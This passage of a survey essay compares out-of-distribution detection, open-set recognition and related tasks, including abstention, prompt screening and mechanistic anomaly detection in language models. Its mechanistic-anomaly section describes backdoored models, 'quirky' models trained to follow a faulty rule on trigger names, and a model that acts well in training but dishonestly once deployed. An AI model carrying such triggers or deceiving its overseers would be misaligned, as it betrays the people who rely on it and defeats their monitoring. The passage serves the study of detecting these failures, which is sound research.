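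The methods have merged more than the names. *Open Horizons* found that the energy score, which comes from out-of-distribution detection, was the most stable across networks. *Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation* (2025) uses "open set" in its title but calls its detection step out-of-distribution detection. It starts from GradNorm, a score from that field, and explains why GradNorm doesn't carry over directly to CLIP. *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) cites OpenMax, maximum concept matching and an open-set test with insect species. These papers can't show how often "open-set" appears at leading venues, but they show that Miyai and colleagues were right that the tasks were merging and premature about the name "open-set".

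### Old tasks under new names in language models

A language model that answers in free text has no list of class names, so a question can't fall outside the known classes. Researchers have therefore defined new tasks, most of which resemble older ones.

| New name | What the system should detect | Closest older task | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Questions it should not answer | Selective classification | The model can decline in words, and for reasons other than doubt |
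| Unsolvable problem detection | Questions with no valid answer | Open-set recognition | The set of possible answers changes with each question |
| Hallucination detection | False or unsupported statements in an answer | Failure detection | One answer can contain both true and false statements |
| Prompt screening | Prompts unlike ordinary, safe ones | Novelty detection | The real target is harm |
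| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Outputs that arise from an unusual internal process | Anomaly detection | The input can look perfectly ordinary |

For a language model, abstention means withholding an answer, and coverage and selective risk apply as they do for an image classifier. But a language model can write "I don't know" without anyone setting a threshold, so there may be no score to adjust if it abstains too rarely. It may also refuse a dangerous request that it could have answered correctly, and an evaluation that counts every refusal as a lost correct answer would penalize that refusal.

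Hallucination detection is the task of predicting which statements in an answer are false or unsupported. One common approach is to ask the model the same question several times and use the agreement between its answers as a score. If nine of ten answers name the same city, the score is 0.9. The detector must first group answers by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" count as the same answer. A classifier with fixed classes doesn't need this step. A model that gives the same false answer ten times still gets a perfect score, much as the airplane in the five-picture example got 0.95 for "dog".

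Unsolvable problem detection comes directly from research on out-of-distribution detection. Miyai and colleagues had defined it in earlier work, and their survey presents it as what out-of-distribution detection becomes for models that can discuss pictures. The test starts from ordinary multiple-choice questions about pictures and makes them unsolvable in three ways. For a picture of a green car and the question "What colour is the car?", the experimenters can

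- remove "green" from the options;
- replace all the options with irrelevant ones, such as "right angle" and "obtuse angle";
- show a different picture, with no car in it.

The first change is the same as Miller and colleagues' removal of the correct class name. However, a CLIP-based detector rejects by comparing a score with a threshold, while the language model has to answer that none of the options is right.

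A model that always declined would get a perfect score on the unsolvable questions, so the main measure is dual accuracy. It gives credit only if the model answers the original question correctly and also declines the unsolvable version, so always declining scores 0%. If a model answers 80 of 100 original questions correctly and declines 50 of the 100 unsolvable versions, its dual accuracy is between 30% and 50%, depending on how many of the 50 it declined are versions of questions it answered correctly.

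LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, two leading open models of 2023, failed completely to withhold answers. GPT-4V did better but fell short of the best possible scores. Some models improved more when given a "None of the above" option, and others when instructed to say that none of the options was correct. The results are old for such systems, but they show that accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't measure the ability to decline to answer.

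### Screening prompts as atypical inputs

Many safety filters for language models learn from examples of harmful prompts, and may miss a new kind of attack. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) instead trains only on safe prompts and flags whatever looks different. This is novelty detection as engineers practised it in the 1990s, applied to text.

Their detector, T3, works in three steps:

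1. Three existing text encoders turn each prompt into lists of numbers. About 40,000 safe prompts provide the reference set.
2. For each encoder, T3 computes four measures of how a new prompt fits among its neighbours, such as whether it lies close enough to any safe prompt. This gives 12 numbers per prompt.
3. A one-class support vector machine, or a mixture of Gaussian densities, learns the usual values of these numbers for safe prompts and gives unusual ones a high anomaly score.

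Two of the four measures use a prompt's nearest neighbours among the other new prompts, so a prompt's score depends partly on which others arrive with it. In the first Yang survey's scheme, this puts T3 somewhere between novelty detection, which scores inputs one at a time, and outlier detection, where all the data is available at once.

The table gives AUROC values for the version with the one-class machine and for the best other system in each test.

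| Source of harmful text | T3 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 99.4% | 92.1% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments (comments on news sites) | 96.8% | 97.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 95.8% | 89.1% (OpenAI's moderation service) |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 81.0% | 88.9% (LlamaGuard 3) |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 60.8% | 85.3% (DuoGuard) |
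| XSTest (short, plainly worded questions) | 58.0% | 84.2% (DuoGuard) |

On OffensEval, with the threshold set to catch 95% of the offensive texts, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues call this a 37-fold improvement over the best competitor, using DuoGuard's 75.2% as the baseline. The Perspective API, a commercial service in the same table, had a lower rate of 51.7%, and T3's improvement over it is about 26-fold.

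The strong results on toxic language may also reflect the form of the texts rather than their safety. The safe texts in these tests are instructions to an assistant, while the offensive ones are tweets and comments. A detector could separate them by form alone, as image detectors separated CIFAR pictures from cropped ones by framing. To rule this out, the test would need to include harmless tweets among the safe texts.

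The weak results at the bottom of the table suggest that harmful prompts are not always out of distribution. Ganguly and colleagues write that attacks are "by definition" out of distribution because they must deviate from natural language, which is plausible for a prompt full of strange symbols. But a person can ask for something harmful in an ordinary sentence, which lies among the safe ones. Bishop's density test likewise could not detect a new class that resembled the known ones. Harmless prompts can also be unusual. On a set of safe prompts that look risky, the version of T3 with Gaussian densities had a false positive rate of 22.2%, compared with 14.8% for LlamaGuard 3.

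### Usual input, unusual process

Mechanistic anomaly detection assesses the computation between a model's input and its answer, whereas every task so far assesses either the input or the answer. Paul Christiano proposed it in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post about joint work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what information a model has internally when its outputs don't show it.

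The post describes a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. In all the training examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. On a new input, the model again predicts that the diamond will appear, but this time because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The prediction is correct and looks just like the earlier ones, but the owner would want a warning because the model reached it in a different way.

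More formally, let f be a number computed from the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear, and let D be a set of trusted inputs. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference

f(x*) − (average of f over D)

comes from the same mechanisms that make f vary within D. ARC contrasts this with ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for inputs that are unusual in themselves. A model can process a strange input in its normal way, or an innocent-looking one in an abnormal way.

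Suppose someone has secretly trained the cat-dog classifier to answer "dog" whenever a small yellow square appears in the corner, a hidden rule called a backdoor. Given a daylight photograph of a dog with such a square, the classifier answers "dog". The class is known and the answer is right, so open-set recognition and failure detection would both accept the photograph. A mechanistic detector should flag it if the square rather than the dog produced the answer.

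ARC suggested testing on backdoors first, because experimenters know exactly which inputs trigger the second mechanism. The larger hope is to catch a model that behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal, and then acts differently in use.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer as well as they could when a prompt contained one of 16 names like "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 names like "Bob". The paper's anomaly detectors learned only from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to tell the two kinds of prompt apart on hard questions with names they had not seen.

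A simple detector, the Mahalanobis distance of the model's internal activations from their usual values, had an average AUROC of 81.6% with Mistral 7B and 74.1% with Llama 3.1 8B. Results varied widely between tasks, and no method worked on all of them. For both models, the best detectors reached 98% to 100% on every type of arithmetic. On questions about the populations of cities, the best detector for Llama reached only 58.1%, although that model had learned both behaviours.

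With Mistral, the detector's AUROC was 82.8% on questions where the two rules lead to the same answer and 79.0% where they lead to different ones. It therefore wasn't relying on wrong answers, which supports the idea behind the field. A measure of how much the model's answers change when someone rephrases the question, similar to the agreement scores used to detect hallucinations, had an AUROC of 50.6%, no better than guessing. The detector may still have responded to the model's internal representation of a Bob-like name, whether or not the model was applying the faulty rule. Using more names made most of the tasks harder, which suggests that earlier detectors had relied on the names.

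Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, do not use activations, because an attacker can train a model so that triggered and ordinary inputs look alike internally. They instead record how the loss on each input varies across many slightly altered copies of the network's weights. If inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted inputs.

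| Input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with the trusted dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted dog | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| New ordinary dog | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dog with yellow square | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

In this invented example, the loss for the dog with the square changes independently of the others, so the detector flags it. The correct label of a new input is unknown, so Keenan and colleagues calculate its loss against the network's original answer. They theorize that a backdoor has to leave ordinary answers intact, so it must depend on combinations of weights that hardly affect those answers.

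They tested the method on Gemma 2-2B, a small language model, with three kinds of backdoor. The table compares the method's AUROC with that of two activation-based detectors.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase | 94.3% | 97.2% | 100% |
| A fact the model must infer from context | 55.4% | 76.1% | 98.2% |
| Deliberately disguised activations | 66.0% | 91.0% | 100% |

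For image networks, Keenan and colleagues used a rating from 0 to 1 that rises when a defence blocks attacks and falls when it spoils correct answers. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. When the attacker had altered 5% of the training data, the new method averaged 0.93 and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. When the attacker had altered only 0.1%, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. They set each detector's threshold at the value that gave it the highest rating, which a user without examples of the attack couldn't do.

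The method is slower than detectors based on activations because it has to run many altered copies of the network and compute gradients. It also needs a set of inputs on which someone trusts the model's mechanisms as well as its answers. Detection got worse only gradually when up to 5% of these trusted inputs contained the trigger.

These results show that detectors can find a planted second mechanism. They are weaker evidence for ARC's larger hope, which depends on what counts as the same reason. A model that always does whatever gains it the most power might answer honestly in training and dishonestly in use for what is, in one sense, the same reason. A definition of "reason" narrow enough to catch this may also flag an honest model that needs a new computation to handle an unfamiliar kind of burglar. This is like the disagreement over whether to reject the dog at night, but it concerns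 unfamiliar computations instead of unfamiliar pictures.

### Which older work the new papers cite

Researchers working on these new tasks cite the older fields more often than Hendrycks and Gimpel or Liang and colleagues did when out-of-distribution detection began. Ming and colleagues cite OpenMax. Ganguly and colleagues cite Bishop's 1994 paper, outlier exposure and the open-set paper by Dhamija and colleagues, and use OpenMax as a comparison method. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), on monitoring language models for misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations, cites a survey of anomaly and out-of-distribution detection with language models.

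Research on mechanistic anomaly detection is less consistently connected to earlier work. ARC compares its problem with anomaly detection in general and credits two earlier papers for the backdoor task. Johnston and colleagues say that many of their methods come from outlier detection and cite a survey of that field, but they cite no work on open-set recognition or selective classification. One of their main detectors is the Mahalanobis score, yet they do not cite the 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues that introduced it for neural networks. Keenan and colleagues do cite that paper.

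Work on reject options remains the least visible of the older fields. Ganguly and colleagues review supervised and unsupervised detection, likelihood ratios and uncertainty without mentioning it. Lu and colleagues include selective classification among the neighbours of out-of-distribution detection, but limit it to uncertainty within the training distribution. That limit excludes very little for a model trained on much of the internet, so the problem of deciding which answers a system should withhold may be the one that still makes the most sense.

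## Whether the separation slowed work on safety

The division into separate fields could have slowed work on safety if researchers spent time reinventing methods, or if their tests favoured monitors that missed dangerous mistakes. It could also have left the people who deploy machine-learning systems unable to choose a monitor or convince a regulator that it works.

Duplicated work is the easiest effect of the separation to find, but most of the duplicated methods took little work to reinvent. A misleading test can do more damage. Suppose a hospital's classifier misreads 50 familiar scans a month and also receives 2 scans showing diseases it never learned. Monitor A flags both unfamiliar scans and 10 of the misread ones, while monitor B flags 1 unfamiliar scan and 30 of the misread ones. If both raise the same number of false alarms, A scores higher on a test that uses only unfamiliar diseases.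 But 40 wrong answers a month reach a doctor with A, compared with 21 with B.

### What the critics show and what they infer

Jaeger and colleagues make the most direct accusation, blaming "historically evolved delimitations between research fields" for comparisons that leave out competing methods. They say the shortcomings in evaluation "constitute major bottlenecks in progress". Their experiments do show that the evaluations misled people, since the plain softmax score did best overall, contrary to what papers in the four fields had claimed.

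The critics infer the effect on progress, and the separation may not be its only cause. Researchers in selective classification already had the task definition and the measure that the critics recommend, but they rarely used that measure to compare methods and seldom tested on shifted data. Sets of corrupted images had been available for harder tests since 2019. A single field could have evaluated methods just as narrowly.

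Better evidence against the separation itself comes from ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and the method of DeVries and Taylor, which Jaeger and colleagues call "excellent examples of artificial separation". Nobody compared these similar methods until 2022, when a comparison showed that all three struggled outside the kinds of test they were designed for. Their weaknesses therefore went unnoticed for about three years. Anyone who built on the methods during that time may have wasted some effort, but the delay did not deprive anyone of a good monitor.

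Guérin and colleagues come closer to showing harm, because they examine which monitor a developer would choose. Of the six monitors they compared, Outside-the-Box was clearly the most cautious when they counted the classifier's errors, but not when they counted out-of-distribution inputs. The benefits of ReAct, a technique that clips a network's largest activations, were also easier to see in the test on errors. A developer who relied on the out-of-distribution results could have overlooked both findings.

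They warn that undetected errors "can lead to catastrophic outcomes for safety-critical applications". They infer this from networks that classify small photographs, and give no example of a deployed system that failed because someone chose the wrong monitor. They also say researchers can correct the problem without drastic changes, since most existing methods and datasets still work with the new target. If so, much of the earlier research remains useful, and only the scoring needs repeating.

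Farquhar and Gal write that the ambiguous use of "out-of-distribution" is "causing confusion and creating risk". The confusion is easy to document. The manual for PyTorch-OOD, a software library of detectors, says that no clear consensus on the names is known and that it may use some of them interchangeably. The risk is harder to establish, because that would take a case in which a developer relied on, for example, a result that held only for new classes when the problem was a failing camera.

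Neither Jaeger and colleagues nor Guérin and colleagues support their case with a citation study. Such a study could measure how separate the fields were, though not whether the separation slowed work on safety. For example, if open-set papers made up 20% of all work on rejecting unfamiliar inputs but received only 4% of the citations that out-of-distribution papers give to such work, they would be cited a fifth as often as expected from their share of the work. The evidence presented so far is much thinner, mainly the reference lists of a few prominent papers.

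### Tasks that a merger would not unite

Some of the fields would have needed different tests in any case. For example, a factory system that checks screws for scratches may have only a detector trained on flawless screws. Without a classifier, there are no classification errors from which to calculate selective risk. Jaeger and colleagues exempt this kind of anomaly detection from their criticism.

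The makers of a medical device that has a classifier may still want it to reject every changed input. Suppose they have measured a 3% error rate on 2,000 scans from one type of machine but have no labelled scans from a second type. A monitor that learned to catch errors on the first machine may miss them on the second, and nobody can find out without labels. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate on the second machine is also below 3%, they would need about 100 labelled scans with no errors, since 0.97^100 is just under 0.05. Until someone collects those scans, rejecting every scan from the second machine is a reasonable policy, even if the classifier would have read most of them correctly.

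Robotics researchers have a different reason to distinguish a shift in the distribution from uncertainty about a particular prediction, which Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*. Studying shifts helps estimate how a fleet of delivery drones will perform on average in a new country. But landing a single drone safely depends on whether its predictions about the ground below are reliable. Those predictions can be wrong about a rare object even if the distribution hasn't changed, because the training data contained too few examples.

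Sinha and colleagues also doubt that either kind of detector measures what matters for a robot. If the drone mistakes one species of tree for another, it can still steer around the tree, but if it fails to see a pedestrian, the result could be disastrous. They want engineers to judge the whole system, including what it does after a bad prediction. Their objection also applies to failure detection, because both mistakes get the same failure label.

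### Obstacles that remain under any name

Even a united field would have faced the difficulty of training a detector to reject kinds of data absent from its training examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when this is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper. In their setting, an algorithm is trained only on familiar examples. They call the task learnable if, as the number of examples grows, one algorithm approaches the best achievable result for every combination of familiar and foreign data under consideration.

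They prove that this requires a single classifier that is as good as possible on familiar inputs and on foreign ones at the same time. If R_in is the error on familiar inputs, R_out the error on foreign ones and α the share of foreign inputs, the condition is

lowest value of [(1 − α) × R_in + α × R_out] = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out

Suppose 20% of familiar pictures and 20% of foreign ones are indistinguishable dark smudges, and all the others are easy to tell apart. Accepting everything makes R_in zero and rejecting everything makes R_out zero, so the right-hand side is zero. But any one classifier must accept or reject the smudges. If 10% of all pictures are foreign, accepting the smudges gives an error of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and rejecting them gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If 90% are foreign, the figures are reversed. The training data contain only familiar pictures and look the same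 in both situations, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them.

The problem remains even without the overlap. Suppose the training data are printed marks with widths of 10.1, 10.4 and 10.9 units. A mark 10.6 units wide could be familiar, or it could belong to an unknown character whose widths fall in the gap between 10.4 and 10.9. Fang and colleagues prove that when familiar and unknown inputs don't overlap, detection is still unlearnable for any family of classifiers that has limited flexibility and can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar.

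They measure flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, roughly the number of inputs that a family of rules can sort in every possible way. For rankings judged by AUROC, a dimension of d rules out learning once the number of possible inputs reaches

(28d + 14) × log(14d + 7)

With d = 10, this is about 1,500, far fewer than the number of possible photographs. In ordinary supervised learning, a limited VC dimension normally guarantees that learning works.

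Fang and colleagues also identify cases in which detection is learnable, such as when pictures clearly differ from the training data in both class and style. They conclude that, in practice, nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. This agrees with experiments, in which the rankings of algorithms shift.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach a less pessimistic conclusion by relaxing the definition of learnability. They allow the number of examples needed to depend on the particular data, instead of requiring one number that works for all cases. Detection then becomes learnable if every foreign input lies more than some known distance τ from all familiar ones. The detector accepts any input within τ of a training example, so it never accepts a foreign input, and it accepts more of the familiar ones as examples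 accumulate.

The number of examples needed can still be impractically large. If each familiar input is one measurement that ranges over 8 units, and τ is 1, four well-placed examples cover the range. With ten such measurements that vary independently, covering all combinations takes at least 420 million examples. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and the benchmarks have convenient properties that the worst cases lack.

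These results apply to new classes whether a researcher calls the task open-set recognition or out-of-distribution detection. Fang and colleagues point out that with a single familiar class, the task becomes one-class novelty detection. Li and colleagues likewise see no simple fix for detectors that rely on an ordinary classifier. But developers can collect labelled examples of a classifier's errors on familiar inputs, so changing the target to failure detection avoids the obstacle for those errors.

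### Detecting changes and coping with them

Another obstacle is that a system may have to reject new classes while still classifying familiar objects in bad weather. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found that many detectors get better at the first task by getting worse at the second. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who built OpenOOD v1.5.) The table shows some of their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The altered pictures contain random noise, and the last column gives the false positive rate for new classes, averaged over six outside datasets.

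| Training | Accuracy, clean pictures | Accuracy, noisy pictures | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with softmax score | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Uniform probabilities for outside examples | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| High energy for outside examples | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| Their own method | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |

Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changes, so a paper that reports only that figure and the false positive rate would miss the cost entirely. The second row uses the same loss as outlier exposure. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on what this does to altered pictures of familiar objects:

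loss on altered pictures ≥ C − √2 × √(L − log K) − 2d

Here L is the outlier-exposure loss on foreign pictures, d measures how different altered and foreign pictures are to the network, and C is a constant. The lowest possible value of L is log K for K classes, or 2.30 for ten classes. If training lowers L from 2.80 to 2.31, the term with the square roots shrinks from 1.00 to 0.12, and the bound rises by 0.88. A network trained to make low-confidence predictions on foreign pictures will therefore also make them on altered ones, unless d is large.

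The theorem concerns the loss, which also rises when a network gives the right answer with less confidence, so it doesn't prove that accuracy must fall. Accuracy did fall in the experiments on CIFAR-10, but the effect nearly disappeared on 200 ImageNet classes. Training towards uniform probabilities left the accuracy on noisy pictures at 74.8%, but lowered the false positive rate only from 58.2% to 53.6%.

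The method in the last row avoids the conflict by separating two kinds of uncertainty. The network outputs one positive number per class, and each number's share of the total is the probability of that class. Outputs of (90, 10) and (9, 1) for "dog" and "cat" both give "dog" a probability of 0.9, but the smaller total means less certainty about that probability. Training lowers the total for outside examples while keeping their class probabilities as they were. The detector can then use the total without reducing the classifier's confidence. The method still needs outside examples for training.

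This conflict would exist whatever people called the two tasks, which partly supports the view that the names did little harm. But evaluating the tasks separately can hide the conflict. Researchers who measured only detection reported progress on networks that had become much worse at handling noise. They could have discovered this by borrowing a test from robustness research.

### What regulators call the problem

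Engineers who have to certify a system usually start from its operational design domain, the conditions under which its designers intend it to work. The term became established in automated driving, where a domain might be motorways in dry weather. For aircraft, Torens and Gupta (2025), at the German Aerospace Center, list altitude, lighting, weather and a permitted area as possible parameters, and give operating only between 10 am and 2 pm as an example of a limit.

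Of the five pictures, a domain of "daylight photographs" excludes the dog at night and the drawing but includes the airplane, which was photographed in daylight. A class-based detector should accept the dog and the drawing and reject the airplane. The designers could add the condition that only cats and dogs will appear, but they would then need a way to check it. An aircraft can check its altitude with an altimeter and its position by satellite, without any learned detector. Out-of-distribution detectors matter most for conditions that no such instrument measures.

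An input can also fall inside the domain but outside the training data. Five altitude bands, four kinds of lighting and four kinds of weather make 80 combinations, and the developers may have no pictures of, say, snow at dusk in the highest band. Torens and Gupta therefore list supervising the conditions separately from checking that they match the training distribution.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "out-of-distribution" differently from most researchers. Its 2024 *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* defines robustness as maintaining performance under all foreseeable conditions, and includes out-of-distribution cases among the adverse conditions. A system is therefore expected to cope with out-of-distribution inputs, whereas most research aims to reject them. The paper's reference list includes Liang and colleagues' paper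 on ODIN, but no work on open-set recognition, novelty detection or reject options. An earlier report by EASA and the company Daedalean (2021) does have sections on out-of-distribution detection and on monitoring systems in operation.

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though no component has broken, such as a camera missing a sign because of low sun. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, where "unknown" means that the engineers have not thought of the scenario. In open-set recognition, an unknown class is one that the classifier has not learned, even if the engineers know it exists. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, builds on ISO 21448 and addresses AI in road vehicles. For medical devices, American, Canadian and British regulators issued principles in 2021 that refer to the "intended patient population"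 and to "dataset drift" after release.

| Term in practice | Nearest research term | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | In-distribution | Designers specify conditions instead of collecting examples |
| Out-of-distribution case (EASA's definition of robustness) | Out-of-distribution input | The system should keep performing |
| Unknown scenario (ISO 21448) | Unknown class | Unknown to the engineers, not just to the classifier |
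| Intended patient population | In-distribution | Defined by people, though scanners can change too |
| Dataset drift | Distribution shift | Concerns a stream of data over time, not single inputs |

The differences make research results hard to use in certification. A developer who has to show that a monitor recognises fog above a certain density learns little from an AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. Merging open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection would not have changed this, since both fields test mainly on new classes.

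Aviation engineers also describe a more basic difficulty, which is defining a system's operational design domain, the conditions under which it is meant to work. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) presented *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* as a first rigorous account of such domains for aircraft. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA makes the operational design domain central but gives developers no further guidance on how to define one. A developer who can't yet say what the system should accept will have trouble certifying a monitor, whatever research field the monitor comes from.

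The rules are also recent. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In a paper for a 2026 aviation meeting, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain". There has been little time to accumulate certification cases that could show whether the research vocabulary hindered anyone.

### Where safety researchers put anomaly detection

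By 2021, researchers who set priorities for AI safety had begun to treat several of the fields as one. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) places anomaly detection under monitoring, one of its four areas of safety research, and says that researchers study it as out-of-distribution detection, open-set detection and one-class learning. Five years earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had not mentioned open-set recognition in its passage on the same problem.

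They want anomaly detectors to warn human operators of hazards and reveal new kinds of misuse. They think the central challenge is that networks have difficulty learning internal representations that also work for unseen anomalies. One symptom they mention is that detectors for large images still could not reliably flag random noise. They do not list the division between fields as an obstacle.

They also ask for few false alarms, because operators stop paying attention to a detector that raises too many. The usual measures do little to show how hard this is. Suppose a detector catches 95% of hazards and wrongly flags 5% of harmless inputs, an excellent result on most benchmarks. If one input in 10,000 is hazardous, a million inputs contain 100 hazards. The detector catches 95 of them and raises 49,995 false alarms, or about 526 for each hazard it catches.

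In this agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues still separate anomaly detection from the question of when a human should override a model, which they discuss under calibration. There they ask for models that can assess their own "domain of competence". Their list of fields that study anomaly detection leaves out reject options and selective classification, which address the override question directly. Later work on language models likewise treats prompt screening and abstention as separate tasks, although a deployed assistant has to handle both strange requests and ordinary questions that it is likely to get wrong.
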